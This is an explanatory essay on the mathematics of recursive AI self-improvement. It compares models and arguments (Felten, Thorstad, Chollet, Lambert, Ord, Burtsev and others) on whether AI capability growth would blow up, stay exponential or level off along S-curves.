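A thousandfold increase in intelligence, from 10 to 10,000, makes the machine only four times as fast at improving itself. In the long run, intelligence at time T grows like T log T, which Felten calls "barely more than linear". With natural logarithms, the slope of T log T is log T + 1, and the logarithm of T log T is log T + log log T. When T is large, log T is by far the largest part of both, so the two sides of the equation agree. When T grows a thousandfold, from 1,000 to a million, T log T becomes two thousand times as large.

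Felten's curve doesn't have a single exponent. Its elasticity is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of intelligence, which is about 0.43 at the start of the table, 0.14 at an intelligence of 1,000, and keeps falling towards 0. Growth in such a system might look quadratic for a while and nearly linear later.

Felten also had a theoretical reason to expect diminishing returns. Complexity theory, which he had studied in depth, examines how much more can be achieved with extra computing, and for many problems the gain is disappointingly small. He found it "very plausible" that machine design has the same diminishing returns as chess, but he didn't claim to know. He concluded that people who predict an explosion must explain why machine design would be different.

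The chess evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. Felten's model assumes that design skill determines how many units of intelligence a machine adds each year. If skill instead determined the percentage added each year, the same logarithm would produce growth faster than exponential, because the percentage would keep rising as intelligence rose. Chess ratings can't be used to decide between these assumptions, because chess programs don't design their successors.

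### Thorstad on the record of research

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses evidence from many fields to argue that research gets harder as it progresses. He compares it to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty to less than one. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would have the same trouble, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is looking for them.

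There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but models of runaway growth already include this effect as β. The outcome depends on whether β is larger than λ, which measures how much extra researchers help. In an AI loop, each discovery also adds research capacity. Thorstad recognizes that these models include diminishing returns, but replies that even a small rate of decline becomes large over many rounds. Yet with p = 1.1, ideas can keep getting harder to find at every doubling, and growth still blows up. His reply works only if β rises over time or λ falls.

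Thorstad also cites a 2022 survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially and performance grew linearly. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, which he thinks few people would accept.

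If intelligence grows only as the logarithm of computing power, exponential growth in intelligence requires computing power to grow faster than exponentially. This is a serious problem for a theory about intelligence, but less serious for the modern efficiency models, which require only more AI researchers, not cleverer ones.

He also uses the example of population growth, which appears in the case for runaway growth too. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that fast growth in the past doesn't show that growth will stay fast over several more factors of ten.

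Thorstad uses this distinction against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued in 2010 that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably produce a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. Chalmers observed that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when most of the easy discoveries had yet to be made, and that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have done his work.

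Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, modelled an AI's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. In his 2014 model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. He suggested that recalcitrance might be low after somebody made the first computer copy of a human brain, because simplifying the copy would allow quick gains. Thorstad accepts this but sees no reason for such gains to continue, and notes that Bostrom expected diminishing returns eventually. Thorstad argues that defenders of an explosion haven't supplied the unusually strong evidence their claim needs, but he doesn't say he has shown that an explosion is impossible. His argument is a good reason not to be confident in an explosion, but it doesn't provide an estimate of p.

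### Chollet and the limits of a brain alone

François Chollet, the creator of a widely used machine learning library, doubted that a mind can improve much by working on itself. Florent Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary of Chollet's 2017 essay, which describes the brain as only one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture. Chollet thought that our surroundings limit our intelligence more than our brains do, and that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. He noted that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expected AI to raise human intelligence at a linear pace, as he thought science does.

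If science advances linearly while the number of scientists grows, then a fixed number of scientists would advance more and more slowly, and p would be below 0. Chollet's position is therefore more pessimistic than it sounds, and it depends on how one measures scientific progress.

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) answered with the example of Go. Human knowledge of Go is stored in centuries of recorded games and in the masters who teach it, much as Chollet describes. The first AlphaGo learned from many recorded human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero started from scratch, played only against itself, and far surpassed every human player in three days.

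Chollet also used the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence at particular tasks. Yudkowsky replied that the average includes worlds without any pattern, where a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is no more likely to land heads again. Our world has patterns, and a mind that finds them well can be good at a very wide range of tasks. For example, people can walk on the Moon and an octopus can't, although evolution prepared neither for it.

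Yudkowsky's reply to the theorem is convincing. His Go example shows that an AI can sometimes succeed without a culture to learn from, but Go is an unusually favourable case because a computer can simulate the whole game and determine who won. *State of play of AI progress* (2025), an essay by Lambert on Interconnects, argues that the systems that have gone furthest beyond people learned in settings that contained nothing but the task, and that building a better language model is not such a task.

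### Lambert's friction

In his 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepts that AI models have become central to building new ones and expects a year or more of rapid progress. But he thinks friction will wear away the gains, so that in hindsight the trend will look "more linear than exponential".

He identifies three kinds of friction:

- Automated research is too narrow. An AI agent can lower a single measure of error, but researchers have to improve many abilities at once without damaging others. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance.
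- More agents add less and less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anybody could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to have similar ideas.
- People control the resources. Managers decide which projects get expensive computing time, and they are unlikely to hand billions of dollars of it to AI systems. Lambert doesn't regard this as a large source of friction.

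Friction slows growth, but it doesn't necessarily make growth linear. If it wastes half of every gain, it halves k but leaves the exponent p unchanged. Friction lowers p only if it gets worse as AI gets better. For example, if every doubling of capability brings enough new complications to cut the speed of research by 20%, p falls by about 0.32. That would reduce a p of 1.2, which gives faster than exponential growth, to 0.88, which gives slower than exponential growth.

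Lambert's remarks about managers and budgets therefore concern k, unless approvals become slower as AI improves. His point about extra agents concerns the exponent, through λ. If the hundredth agent adds nothing, λ is close to 0, and growth is slower than exponential whenever ideas get harder to find. But part of this friction comes from human supervisors and might disappear if AI systems could direct one another. Lambert expects AI supervisors to run into the same problem but gives no measurements.

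The narrowness of automated research is harder to classify. If AI can do only some of the tasks, human researchers set the pace, and p stays low however good the AI is at its share. But that share can grow, and Anthropic's figure of 26% at level AL4 is several months newer than Lambert's essay.

Lambert also relies on what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake", the idea that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. This is a claim about the exponent, and it is his only argument that would apply equally to a company with unlimited money and perfectly organised AI researchers. But it would produce linear growth only if β exceeded λ by 1, and Lambert doesn't estimate either one.

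His 2025 essay does suggest watching the share of computing power that companies give to research. If extra computing power for research brought very rapid progress, companies would put research ahead of serving customers. A falling share for research would therefore be a sign that the feedback is weak, though an ambiguous one, because revenue from customers also buys computers for later research.

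## The case for growth that speeds up but never blows up

Under the rule dA/dt = kA^p, growth that is faster than exponential always blows up. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) that under other rules, the percentage growth rate can keep rising forever without A ever becoming infinite. He thinks this is the more likely outcome if self-improving AI accelerates, because every round of self-improvement takes time.

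### A test for any rule

Ord replaces kA^p with f(A), which can be any rule that gives the speed of improvement at each level of capability. If the speed is f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the blow-up:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If A grows at a rate f(A) that is positive at every level from its starting value A₀ up, the total time it takes to pass every finite level is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to infinity. A blows up at a finite time t* if this total is finite, and never blows up if it is infinite. With f(A) = A² and time in years, for example, the total is 1/A₀, so a system that starts at 1 blows up after one year.

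Growth faster than exponential requires less than blow-up does. The percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, only has to rise past every fixed level as A increases. A power law with p above 1 meets both conditions, so the difference between them is easy to miss.

The rule f(A) = A log A (with natural logarithms) meets only the weaker condition. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which grows without limit, although very slowly, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), a "double exponential" because the exponent itself grows exponentially.

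In this kind of growth, A squares at regular intervals, rather than doubling at regular intervals as it would in ordinary exponential growth. If t is in years, A takes about eight months to go from 10 to 100, another eight to reach 10,000, and another eight to reach 100 million.

The table compares three systems that start at A = 2 with the same speed.

| Year | Exponential, f proportional to A | Double exponential, f = A log A | Hyperbolic, f proportional to A² |
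|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 168 | blow-up at year 1.44 |
| 3 | 16 | 1.1 million | – |
| 4 | 32 | 27 quadrillion | – |

After one year, the double exponential is slightly ahead of a hyperbola that will blow up about five months later. The double exponential's elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which falls from 2.4 at the start to 1.14 when A reaches 1,000 but always stays above 1. So growth can have an elasticity above 1 at every level and still never blow up. An elasticity that stays above 1 by some fixed margin, as in the power-law rule, guarantees a blow-up, but a blow-up is also possible without such a margin.

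A small change in the growth rate can determine whether A blows up. If A grows at a rate of A × (log A)^1.01, it does blow up, though only after about a century if it starts at 2. A rate of A log A log log A gives triple-exponential growth, which never blows up.

Ord suggests one way A log A might arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed the same rule in 2003, for much the same reason. He thought long-run data already showed double-exponential growth, and he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But crowding among researchers, or ideas getting harder to find, could easily push growth out of this narrow range. Ord says the possibility would deserve little more than a footnote if improvement were continuous.

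### Improvement in rounds

The equations so far assume that every gain in capability speeds up the next one immediately, but real feedback takes time. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap. In AI development, the steps may last months or years. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time, a term also used in the study of epidemics, populations and nuclear chain reactions.

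Suppose each round takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. The continuous version of this rule blows up after one year, but the version with rounds never does, because only a finite number of rounds finish in any finite time and each adds a finite amount. This holds however large the gain per round is, and even if the rounds get shorter, provided they never fall below some minimum length.

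For a blow-up, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. When improvement comes in rounds, A blows up if, and only if:

- the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time, which he calls the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher of paradoxes about infinitely many steps;
- the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

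The proof has three cases. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. If the second fails, A never exceeds some ceiling. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and A passes every finite level by then.

The next table shows how quickly the rounds have to shorten.

| Length of round n, in years | First 1,000 rounds take | First million rounds take | All rounds take |
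|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 7.5 years | 14.4 years | no limit |
| 1/n^1.01 | 7.3 years | 13.5 years | about 101 years |
| 1/n² | 1.6 years | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 1/2^n | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

Moravec's chips follow the same pattern, since the time for the nth round shrinks like 1/n if the speed-up is linear and like 1/n² if it is quadratic. Ord reports that Moravec later found the border between the two cases: growth blows up only if the nth machine is faster than the first by a factor greater than n log n log log n, continued through ever more nested logarithms. The same chain of logarithms marks the border for f(A) in the continuous equations.

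If rounds shorten too slowly, growth never blows up, however large the gain per round. Ord gives two examples. In the first, round n lasts 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after about two years it has 620 digits. In the second, round n lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A million rounds take more than 13 years and raise A by about 14. Yet the second system blows up after about 101 years, and the first never does. Anyone living through the first 100 years would still find the first system far more explosive.

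Generation time is the length of a round, while doubling time also depends on how much each round achieves. A one-second round that doubles A and a two-second round that quadruples it have the same doubling time. In the example where each year-long round adds A², the doubling time is 12 months in the first round, 7.6 in the second, 4.3 in the third and 2.2 in the fourth. It falls towards zero, but there is no blow-up because each round still takes a year. Shrinking doubling times are a sign of faster-than-exponential growth, but a blow-up also requires the rounds to get shorter.

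### Delays and random discoveries

Ord notes that a fixed delay also rules out a blow-up when it is added directly to the continuous equations. Li, Gao and colleagues proved this for a version of Jones's research equation in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026). In their model, better software immediately makes new ideas harder to find, but adds to the AI workforce only after a deployment delay. During any period as long as the delay, the size of the workforce depends only on progress made before that period began, so growth in that period is finite, however large r is.

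For illustration, they set r at about 1.39 and start with a growth rate equivalent to doubling every four and a half months. Without a delay, the curve blows up after about 17 months. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months. Capability could then go from a thousand times its starting level to a million times in about half a year, and to a trillion times in the next half-year.

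The delay, not the one-at-a-time arrival of discoveries, prevents the blow-up in this model. In another model by Li and colleagues, discoveries arrive at random and take effect at once, and each one shortens the average wait for the next. Growth is then certain to blow up if r is above 1 and never does if r is 1 or below, so chance affects only the date. If each discovery improves the software by 1%, the blow-up has a 90% chance of falling between 15.5 and 17.9 months from the start. If each one improves it tenfold, the range is about 7 to 57 months.

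These results leave a gap, because some improvements in AI take effect almost immediately and others don't. A company can give its AI researchers a better harness today but may have to wait months for a better model. Li and colleagues say their proof does not cover a loop in which some improvements take effect instantly and others after a delay.

Their reasoning can be extended to a simple case where instant gains supply part of λ, the exponent for research effort, and delayed gains supply the rest. Over any period shorter than the delay, past progress has already fixed the delayed part, so growth can blow up only if the instant part alone is larger than β. Slow feedback from new models could make growth much faster, but it could not make growth blow up if the instant part is too small.

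Another objection is that when rounds are short, growth that never blows up is little more reassuring than growth that does. If the A² example has ten rounds a year, each adding a tenth of A², then A is only about 6 after one year, when the continuous curve becomes infinite. Six months later it is about 16,000, and one round after that it is about 26 million.

Ord largely accepts this point. He thinks a hyperbola could describe an intelligence explosion well over a wide range of capabilities before it stopped fitting. His theorem helps to show that the fit would fail roughly where the predicted doubling time becomes as short as one round.

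### What rising growth rates can show

Suppose that some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability stays finite at every date, whereas under the power-law rule, rising percentage growth means that p is above 1 and a blow-up is coming. Ord gives the smooth version of growth with this steadily rising rate as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. Compounded monthly, the same pattern multiplies capability by about 310 in the first year and by about 81 million over two years.

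In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the blow-up. If the rate were 10% after one month and 20% after two, it would be infinite after three. A rate of 30% after three months would rule out that hyperbola but not a later blow-up, since the growth rate could start to climb faster.

The blow-up test depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, so no measurement over a limited range can settle the matter without strong assumptions about f(A). Ord treats a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far generation times could fall.

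Even telling an explosion from steady exponential growth might take too long. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who knows much more than a real one would. This observer sees every discovery, knows how often discoveries arrived at the start, and knows exactly how much each one would speed up the next if the feedback were explosive. If each discovery raises capability by 1%, the observer needs 130 of them to keep the chance of error below 5%. In their illustration, that takes about 6.6 months and leaves an average of ten months before the blow-up. If each discovery doubles capability, nine are enough, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two months.

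### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks there is probably a minimum generation time. If each round also improves A by a constant percentage, growth would go through four phases:

1. Human researchers do the work, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens the rounds, so the percentage growth rate climbs. Growth is faster than exponential.
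3. The rounds can't get much shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a limit, perhaps in hardware, algorithms or data, and levels off.

The first of the middle two phases can look like the start of a blow-up. For example, suppose that each round makes AI 20% more capable. The first round takes six months, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before, either forever or until a round takes two weeks.

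| Year | Rounds finished with a two-week minimum | Capability with a two-week minimum | Capability with no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 34 | about 490 | blow-up |
| 6 | 60 | about 56,000 | – |

The two cases are identical for the first four and a half years. Without a minimum round length, all the rounds together take five years, but with one, growth settles at a constant rate of about 115-fold a year until something else limits it.

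The third phase is less well supported than the theorem. Growth at machine speed is exponential only if each round adds the same percentage as the last, even though earlier rounds have already found the easier improvements. If the percentage gains shrink, growth is slower than exponential. If they rise with capability, growth stays faster than exponential even after the rounds stop getting shorter. Ord finds constant percentage gains "quite plausible", but he gives no data for them and accepts that other versions are possible.

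### How short rounds could become

Growth never blows up with any fixed minimum length for a round, but the minimum greatly affects how fast growth can get. In the example above, a minimum of three months would limit growth to about a doubling a year, compared with 115-fold a year for a minimum of two weeks.

The slowest loop Ord considers runs through chip-making tools. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on today's chips, might take decades to design. AI could speed up the design, but somebody would still have to build the machines and get them working.

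A harness is at the other extreme, with rounds that take seconds, but it is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A model that repeatedly redesigned its own harness would probably make some progress and then stall, because the model itself would not change. This loop could come much closer than the others to meeting the theorem's Zeno condition, but it would probably fail the boundlessness condition.

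Training lies in between, as better pretraining takes months to design and carry out. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* uses full automation of the research and engineering at a leading AI company as its central example of a software loop. Even that would not remove the wait for a training run. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that make each new generation quicker to train, so that each round of improvement is shorter than the last. They don't suggest that this could continue forever, and Ord expects training times to reach a firm minimum.

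If better algorithms halve the computation that a given model needs, a company can train that model in half the time or train a better one in the same time, but it can't fully do both. A company that used all its efficiency gains to build better models would keep its generation time constant, and capability would then never blow up, however good the models became.

Rounds may be shorter in post-training, the stage that adapts a pretrained model, often by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Ord gives no figure for how long a round takes or how short it could become. A loop that used only post-training might also stall if the underlying model needed replacing, as a harness loop would.

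Checking the results could set another minimum on how long each round takes. A discovery doesn't complete a round until it is in use, and using a wrong one can set research back. Li and colleagues describe a recent case from mathematics that shows how producing results can get ahead of checking them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. A day later, the collection was down to 719 because of a sign error. For AI research, the equivalent check may be a training run or a long experiment, and generating ideas faster doesn't make those shorter.

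None of these estimates comes from systematic measurement. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning in post-training. Unlike capability scores alone, a series of these figures would show whether generation times are still getting shorter or have begun to level off.

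## The case for a temporary acceleration

A self-improvement loop could produce faster than exponential growth for a while and then weaken. Its elasticity would start above 1 and fall below it as AI neared some limit, or as progress depended more on work that AI wasn't speeding up. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that friction in finite natural systems usually turns explosive growth into an S-shaped curve long before any blow-up. They don't know when this would happen in AI research. The last of Ord's four phases of an explosion is also a plateau.

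### Logistic growth

The simplest S-curve comes from adding a brake to the exponential rule:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The speed peaks when A reaches half of K, then falls as A approaches the ceiling without reaching it. The elasticity is 0.99 when A is at 1% of the ceiling, 0.89 at 10%, 0 at 50%, and negative beyond that.

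With A = 1 at the start, the solution is:

A(t) = K/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−kt))

The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with two logistic curves that have the same k.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | about 32,800 | 970 | about 31,700 |
| 20 | about 1.05 million | 999 | about 512,000 |
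| 25 | about 33.6 million | 1,000 | about 971,000 |

After five years the three columns are almost the same. The percentage gap between a logistic curve and its exponential nearly equals the percentage of the ceiling the logistic curve has reached, so at 1% of the ceiling the gap is about 1%. If measurements have a 10% error, the slowdown can't be detected until A is about a tenth of the ceiling, K, when little more than three doublings remain.

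With one doubling a year, raising the ceiling a thousandfold delays the slowdown by only ten years, because a thousandfold gain is ten doublings. In general, the slowdown comes at a time of about log(K)/k, where K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate. *Cancer recurrence times from a branching process model* (2019) applies this formula to tumours.

Fitting a logistic curve to early data doesn't reliably show where growth will level off. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), data from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve were consistent with an extremely wide range of ceilings.

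The point at which AI progress stops accelerating is hard to locate, as a recent attempt shows. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, based on how long they take humans. METR found that this had grown exponentially since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the same 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to a version of GPT-5.1 released in November 2025. In their fit, the growth rate had already peaked in June 2025.

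Their curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR fitted the logarithms of the time horizons. Later results also count against the early bend. METR's chart still showed exponential growth at its last point, Claude Mythos in May 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data.

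### Where the ceiling might be

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes several kinds of ceiling, which could be at very different heights. The table lists five of them with changes that might raise them, some of which come from Genewein and colleagues.

| Ceiling | Why progress might stop there | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn about the world, and some chaotic systems are impossible to predict | Nothing |
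| Resources | The solar system has only one star | Slow expansion to other stars |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | A different technology, such as analogue computing |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than another kind of program on the same hardware | A new architecture or way of learning |
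| Training data | The data lack much of what people know but can't put into words | Simulations, AI-generated data and practice in the real world |

Growth stops at the lowest ceiling that nobody manages to raise. An explosion could therefore end far below the limits of intelligence itself, though Ord points out that people often picture it ending only there and so imagine the result as perfectly rational or all-knowing. The first AI in the loop might even have weaknesses that stop it from getting near any of the ceilings in the table, in which case two explosions with different starting points could end at different levels. A shortage of computing power could also slow the loop long before the solar system ran out of energy.

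Training data shows how hard it is to tell a lasting limit from a temporary one. Models are growing faster than the supply of new text to train them on, and training a model repeatedly on its own unselected output can make it worse. But Genewein and colleagues describe a way around this, in which a model uses extra computation to improve its answers and the next model trains on the improved answers. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, learned in a similar way. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data might slow progress without stopping it.

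They are less sure about two other obstacles. The first is that today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed. A model trained only on science from before Newton, however much of it, would probably not arrive at general relativity. If AI can't form new concepts of this kind, a single system might level off near human ability, although large groups of such systems could still go further. The second is that nobody yet knows how to test general intelligence quickly and reliably once it exceeds our own. Without tests to show whether a new system is better than the old one, the loop could stall or start to make its systems worse.

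### Growth spurts

Growth can also stall because AI improves only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They suppose that building an AI system involves two necessary processes, and that the computing costs of the two add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, the overall efficiency A follows from:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Each fraction is the computing power one process needs, since efficiency is the inverse of that amount. If both processes start with an efficiency of 2, each needs 0.5 units, so the total is 1 and A is 1. If AI then makes the second process 10 times as efficient, the total falls to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and A rises to 1.82. A 100-fold improvement raises A to 1.98. Even if the second process needed no computing power, A would only reach 2.

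This arithmetic is called Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. He argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel, so the remaining parts limit the overall speedup. With AI, the limit depends heavily on how much of the cost AI can reduce.

| Share of cost that AI can reduce | Overall gain if that share becomes 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Free |
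|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The feedback weakens because the improved process becomes a smaller part of the total. In the 50% case, a 1% gain in the second process at first raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After a tenfold improvement, another 1% gain adds only 0.09%, and after a hundredfold improvement it adds 0.01%.

A spurt can look like the start of an explosion. Suppose AI can improve the process that makes up 90% of the cost, and the efficiency of this process grows by 100% a year when A is 1, by 200% a year when A is 2, and so on in proportion. The equation for A is then:

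dA/dt = A²(1 − A/10)

Without the bracket, this would be the p = 2 case of the power-law rule, which grows to infinity after one year. With the bracket, growth goes as follows.

| Overall efficiency | Year reached | Percentage growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% a year |
| 2 | 0.58 | 160% a year |
| 5 | 1.02 | 250% a year |
| 9 | 1.33 | 90% a year |
| 9.9 | 1.58 | 10% a year |

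For the first year, the percentage growth rate rises and the elasticity is above 1, which meets Cunningham and colleagues' definition of self-sustaining acceleration. Half a year later, growth has almost stopped. It would resume only if AI became able to improve the other process too.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with tasks whose results are hard to check, such as designing new architectures. Some of the easily checked tasks also have limited room for improvement. Kernels, for example, are small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. If today's kernels use 50% of what a chip can do, perfect ones would only double the efficiency. Other algorithms have already improved by several powers of ten and may still improve a great deal.

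However, the formula applies only where the total is the sum of the resources each part uses. A better kernel makes each calculation faster and a better architecture needs fewer calculations, so the gains multiply. If AI improved kernels twofold and people improved architectures tenfold, the whole would become 20 times as efficient. Kernels would stop improving after their twofold gain, but that wouldn't reduce the gain from better architectures.

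### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines strong early feedback, a delay and a ceiling in one model. At its centre is a reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic, which tells how many people each infected person goes on to infect:

R = χa/σ

- The gain, a, is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research.
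- The Greek letter χ (chi) is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, training and deployment.
- The Greek letter σ (sigma) is how much harder the same improvement makes further progress.

Suppose that 1% better AI could make later research 0.8% more productive, but slow human review wastes a quarter of this, leaving 0.6%. If the same improvement makes further progress 0.4% harder, R is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1, and their effects fade when it is below 1. Burtsev measures capability as the logarithm of cost savings on a fixed set of tasks, so apart from the delay, this is the same threshold as the one for r, the returns to research. Extra money or researchers speed up the loop without changing R, much as a higher k leaves p unchanged.

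The delay, τ (tau), is the time before an improvement makes research more productive. It limits how fast a small lead over the expected path can grow. However much a company spends, the lead grows by at most a factor of R per delay, a continuous rate of ln(R)/τ. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the lead can at most double every six months. Halving the delay would double the maximum rate. When R is just above 1, the lead grows so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress.

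The acceleration ends because current methods can raise capability only up to some frontier. In Burtsev's main examples, σ is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the frontier and 20 nine-tenths of the way there. Because σ grows without limit near the frontier and the feedback does not, R must eventually fall below 1.

Burtsev worked through several cases with a delay of half a year. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, halfway to the frontier, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds human ability, 80% of the way. Without feedback, AGI takes 24 years, which he chose to fit recent expert surveys. The second column below follows from his formulas.

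| Gain, a | Highest value of R | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev presents these cases as illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly, and he chose values that would produce different kinds of behaviour. The model also assumes a fixed frontier, which guarantees that its acceleration is temporary, so it is not evidence that a real acceleration would be temporary.

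In the model, temporary or weak feedback can have lasting effects. With a gain of 3, R barely exceeds 1 and falls back below 1 well before AGI, yet AGI arrives 11 years earlier than it would without feedback. With a gain of 0.5, R never comes close to 1, but ASI arrives about 22 years earlier.

Burtsev also considers companies that learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number, R, of 0.7 from their own work, and each also benefits from the other's improvements with a strength of 0.4. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but the pair's combined R is 1.1. Measuring only one company's loop could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

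### New methods and distant ceilings

Three of the ceilings (hardware, algorithms and data) come from current methods, and a new method could raise them. In Burtsev's model, a breakthrough moves the frontier outwards and raises R at once, so growth might come in several bursts with slower periods between them. Something similar happened in the 2000s, when clock speeds stopped rising and chip makers put more processors on each chip.

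A chain of S-curves can look like a single exponential for a long time. If a new method arrives every two years and each one eventually multiplies capability by 10, capability grows about tenfold every two years. If methods start to arrive every four years, the annual growth factor falls from 3.2 to 1.8. The long-run trend then depends less on how quickly AI can improve a given method than on how often people or AI systems find the next one.

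Ge and colleagues suggest that AI has already gone through one such change. Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning, which companies began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The first curve was steepest in November 2024, and the second was due to be steepest in June 2026. The model predicts a plateau unless there is another breakthrough of similar size. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results up to May 2026 can do little to distinguish the two forecasts.

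A fixed set of S-curves can't sustain exponential growth. Suppose five technologies each improve by 20% a year and their gains multiply. Together they improve by 149% a year. As they level off one by one, the combined rate drops to 107%, then 73%, 44%, 20% and finally zero. New technologies have to replace the old ones to keep the rate constant, and they have to arrive faster or bring larger gains to make the rate rise.

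Genewein and colleagues think that even AI systems below human level could speed up the search for new kinds of algorithm, but they consider the timing of such breakthroughs almost impossible to predict. Past breakthroughs are some reason to expect more, but we can't infer from them that the next will arrive before current methods stop yielding gains.

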